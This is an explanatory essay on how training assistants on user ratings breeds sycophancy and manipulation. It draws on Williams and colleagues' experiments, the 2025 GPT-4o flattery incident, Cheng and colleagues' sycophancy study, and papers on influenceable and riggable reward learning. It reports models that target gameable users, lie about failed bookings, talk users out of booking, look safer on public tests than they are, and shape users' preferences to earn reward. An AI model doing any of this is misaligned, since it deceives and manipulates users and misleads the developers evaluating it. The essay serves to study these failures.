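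Even if only a few users are gameable, targeting them raises the average rating. Suppose 2% of users are gameable and rate encouragement 1 and sound advice 0, while everyone else does the reverse. Giving everyone sound advice produces an average rating of 0.98, and encouraging everyone produces 0.02. Giving each user the response they rate 1 raises the average to 1. The gain from targeting shrinks with the number of gameable users but remains above zero as long as there are any, although training might fail to find a very small gain.

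Williams and colleagues tried two main countermeasures. First, they mixed conversations from standard safety datasets into the training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when up to 75% of the data came from those datasets. But it improved the model's scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language, so the model looked safer than it was.

They also had GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and remove the harmful ones from the training data, however the user had rated them. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the therapy and politics settings, it caught most of the bad conversations, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for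 example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. This question is harder to catch than a lie because an honest assistant might ask it too.

The public tests often failed to detect the harm even without the safety data. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original, presumably because the test questions did not contain the cues that triggered the behaviour. A developer could search the training conversations, but outsiders do not have them.

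The study's main weakness is that no real users took part. Williams and colleagues say that repeatedly releasing such models to real users would be expensive and might be unethical, and they concede that the setting where users enjoy harmful actions is unrealistic. They also point out that a model usually knows nothing about a paid rater, so it can't tailor its flattery to that person. Using paid raters would therefore prevent targeted flattery, but not flattery that works on most people. The developer would also lose some useful information, because a paid rater can't tell whether advice helped the person who asked for it.

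### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, a real product went wrong in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

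The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery. Suppose an honest reply scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.6 on ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. The flattering reply scores higher overall once ratings carry more than half the weight. A developer who raised that weight gradually might see no problem until the model's behaviour changed.

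This was an early assessment of an update that also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so it does not isolate the effect of the ratings. But it does explain why testing failed. The automated tests looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured flattery. The small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response, and later called that decision wrong. The user trials relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal the training had rewarded, so they were poorly suited to revealing the problem.

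OpenAI has since said that it will test for flattery before release and will let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when users like the model in trials.

### How much assistants flatter, and whether users mind

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured flattery in 11 models by how often they endorsed users' actions, which they did 50% more than people did. It also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are at fault in a dispute. The community had judged every one of these posters to be at fault, but on average the models told them they were not 51% of the time. Because the sample includes only people judged to be at fault, it doesn't show how often the models wrongly blame someone.

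The researchers then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering assistant. On 7-point scales, people who talked to the flattering one rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they intended, not what they went on to do. But the ratings show the same conflict as the GPT-4o trial, because people preferred the assistant that made them less willing to make up with someone.

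This work appeared in *Science* in March 2026, according to the references in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026). That paper describes flattery as a failure at the boundary between getting on with people and being honest with them. Training models to be pleasant may cause this failure. *Pander Score* (2026) cites an April 2026 *Nature* article whose title states that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

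Developers often train assistants to score well on a preference model, a program that predicts which replies people will prefer. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write several replies to each prompt and kept the one that a preference model scored highest. Choosing from more replies imitates stronger training. The preference model sometimes scored replies that could weaken users' control over their own judgement highest even when better ones were available, but its bias towards them was weaker than raw user ratings would suggest. The prompts were artificial, and the program that classified the replies was inconsistent. Some of its classifications depended only on whether the assistant had added a phrase such as "but you know best". A model trained against that classifier could learn to add the phrase without changing its advice.

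### Preferences that change under influence

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that an assistant can change what its user wants, so training on user ratings would still be a problem even if the ratings measured those wants perfectly.

In this model, a person has a state of mind θ, which includes anything that affects how the person judges events. An action can change both the outside world and θ. Each state of mind has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so the same event can be good under one and bad under another. To tell an agent what to maximise, designers have to specify which θ's reward function to use at each step.

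Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, Derek longs to be a poet but does nothing about it. If his assistant encourages him, he writes, but he hates being a poet. If the encouragement stops, he stops writing and his longing returns. Suppose the assistant plans for three years. Derek values each year of poetry at 10 while he longs to be a poet, but at −10 while he is one. He always values a year without poetry at 0. These numbers are invented, but the resulting plans match those in the paper.

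| Plan | Judged by his initial preferences | Judged by his preferences each year | Judged by his final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never encourage him | 0 | **0** | 0 |
| Encourage him for two years, then stop | 20 | −20 | **20** |
| Encourage him for all three years | **30** | −30 | −30 |

The best plan depends on which of Derek's preferences we use to judge the assistant. If we use his initial preferences, it should keep him writing to the end, however miserable he becomes. If we use his preferences in each year, it should leave him alone. If we use his final preferences, it should encourage him for two years and then stop, so that he ends up longing to write again and looks back on those years with approval. The assistant does best on this last standard by shaping the preferences used to judge it.

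Judging by momentary preferences gives a sensible answer here, but it fails in another of the paper's examples, where an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. He values the first at −100, but it turns him into a believer who values each later one at 100. Over three steps, converting Bob earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone earns 10 per step, or 30 in total.

Diana is tired and doesn't want her digital trainer to nudge her into exercising, but she is glad of the nudges once she has started. Carroll and colleagues give her the same numbers as Bob. Many people would want the assistant to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, but any rule that uses only the numbers gives the same answer for both, so someone has to judge the influence itself.

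They compare eight objectives, which differ in whose judgement counts.

| Who judges each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at that moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Rewards producing a favourable judge |
| The person at the start | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| The person as they would have developed without the agent | Gives no credit for helping them develop better |
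| The person at that moment, if the agent leaves their development unchanged | Often allows only inaction |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | Misses delayed harm and makes the agent less capable |
| One state of mind chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every state of mind the person could reach | Often allows only inaction |

The last objective is the researchers' own proposal. A plan passes if the person would judge it at least as good as doing nothing in every state of mind they could reach. The agent then picks a passing plan that no other passing plan clearly beats. This rules out harm by any of the person's possible standards, but it also rules out encouraging Derek or nudging Diana, because each of them would object in one of their possible states of mind.

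Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious. Their examples are tiny, and they assume that the designers know every reward function, but one example is enough to show that an objective can fail. Knowing users better would not remove these failures. They also count side effects as influence, so what they call an incentive is closer to Carey's impact incentive than to a control incentive.

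Using longer-term feedback doesn't solve the problem either. OpenAI's first statement about GPT-4o, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user who rated a response a week later would know if a booking had never happened, and might know if advice had been bad. But the rating would also reward the assistant for changing the user's mind if the change lasted a week. Carroll and colleagues find the same trade-off in general. A longer horizon can reveal the delayed harms of influence, as when clickbait makes readers distrust a site, but it also gives the agent more time to benefit from people it has changed.

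### Asking the question that gets the easy answer

An assistant could instead learn what its user wants and then pursue that. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) shows what can go wrong when an agent learns its goal while pursuing it. In the paper's example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. Banking is easier and earns a reward of 10, while medicine earns 1. If the child knows that its mother will say banker and its father doctor, it can choose its own goal by deciding which parent to ask.

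They call a learning process *unriggable* if the reward function that the agent can expect to end up with is the same for every policy π:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{learned}} \mid \pi] = \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{learned}} \mid \pi'] \quad \text{for all } \pi, \pi'$$

The child's process fails this test, because asking the mother leads to one reward function and asking the father leads to the other. An agent with a riggable process may even choose an action that lowers its reward under every goal it might learn. If asking the mother subtracts 1 from the reward under both goals, the child still asks her, because it then gets a reward of 9 as a banker instead of 1 as a doctor.

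Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a small grid version of this problem, where each move subtracted 0.1 from the reward. When the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, the agent walked to the mother for an answer it already knew and earned 9.5, although going straight to the money would have earned 9.9. When both parents would say doctor, the agent avoided asking and went for the money. This earned 4.9 by the agent's own reward estimate, which was still split between the two goals, but −0.1 by the parents' standard.

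In a conversation, an assistant could similarly help produce a preference that it then satisfies, without saying anything false. For example, if a short report is easier to write well than a thorough one, the assistant could ask whether the user would like to keep things brief, or avoid asking at all.

An agent may still be able to manipulate a process that passes the unriggable test. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program should try to make white or black win, and the program can swap the two goals beforehand without changing which side it plays. After the swap, each goal still has a probability of one half, but the program only has to lose on purpose, which is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition, calling a process *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world determine the reward function and the agent only discovers them.

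Any learning process can meet this condition if the agent pursues the goal it would have learned under some fixed default policy. On the grid, the default was to ask the mother, and an agent built this way asked when it needed to know and did not waste moves on pointless questions. The counterfactual oracle used the same idea. However, designers have to define in advance what counts as asking and what counts as a parent. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Users correct their assistants all the time and would not want to give that up. To avoid changing people's preferences, the method relies on what they would have said by default, which may not be what they want after a useful conversation.

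### Whose preferences should decide

Going by what users want now is the simplest answer, but it can favor flattery. The users who tried the GPT-4o update liked it, and Cheng's participants preferred the flattering assistant. Going by present preferences would also make an assistant less useful as a tutor or therapist, since people often go to one because they want to change. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that it is wrong to prevent a legitimate change in someone's values, as well as to cause an illegitimate one. The case for present preferences is that users know their own lives, and an assistant that overrules them for their own good can be as oppressive as one that manipulates them. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence its users, partly because they wanted to make their own decisions.

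A more demanding standard is to give people what they would want on reflection. By this standard, flattery is bad even when users enjoy it, because many would object if they saw how it affected their judgement. The standard also allows teaching, which most pupils are glad of later. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) applies a similar idea to moral judgements that shift over time, and suggests that an AI system should follow changes that come from careful thought but might ignore others.

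But nobody can observe what a user would want after ideal reflection, so the assistant or its developer has to guess, and the guess can be badly wrong. When Williams and colleagues let one of their trained models reason in private before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. An assistant could ask users to think a decision through before it helps, but that would be tiresome for everyday tasks. The assistant could also steer users toward a conclusion that serves its own goals.

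Judging influence by whether a person consented to it avoids having to rank their preferences. Someone who asks for help to stop smoking has agreed to be influenced, so the assistant may press its arguments. A request for directions does not give that consent. This standard distinguishes a coach from a manipulator, even though both change what people want. Carroll and colleagues note that their model cannot directly express preferences about being influenced, and suggest that adding a way to do so might capture personal autonomy better.

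Consent is less clear when people change their minds. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and order her a burger. Obeying would make her earlier request worthless, but refusing would override an adult's clear instruction. People may also agree because the assistant has talked them into it, and those who trust it too much will agree most readily. A strict consent rule would also prevent the assistant from telling people useful things they haven't asked to hear. For example, it couldn't tell someone who asks only for help wording an angry letter that they started the quarrel.

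Developers can set rules for how an assistant may influence users without deciding which preferences are right. Under such rules, an assistant may change a user's mind, but not by lying, hiding relevant facts or exploiting loneliness. Developers can check some of these rules by reading the conversation and the record of what the assistant did, without knowing what the user thinks or feels. For example, a false claim that a booking succeeded breaks the rule against lying even if the user is pleased. That rule takes away little that people want from an assistant, because it still allows honest persuasion and comfort.

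Rules that forbid particular means leave the assistant's incentive in place, so it can look for a means they allow, as the booking assistant did. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead proposes comparing the user's preferences with how they would have developed under a baseline policy, and capping both the total difference and the change at any one step. This would slow down manipulation of any kind, but it would also restrict a teacher whose pupil comes to love mathematics in an afternoon. The general impact penalty likewise weakened the Go program's play, because it didn't distinguish wanted influence from unwanted.

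*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects to treating preferences as the foundation of alignment. Rules about how an assistant may influence users partly meet that objection. These rules seem the best place to start, because developers can enforce some of them without first settling what a person really wants. Users could then consent to stronger influence for purposes such as coaching. But rules and consent are not enough to judge an assistant that says only true things and selects them to please its user. That judgment also requires considering what the user would think on reflection.

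In practice, the developer usually decides which influences on users are legitimate. OpenAI's published principles for its models discouraged flattery before the GPT-4o update, and after withdrawing the update, the company said it was responsible for interpreting users' feedback correctly. But Cheng and colleagues point out that flattery brings users back, which gives companies little commercial reason to reduce it. A developer may therefore profit from some of the influences it ought to forbid.
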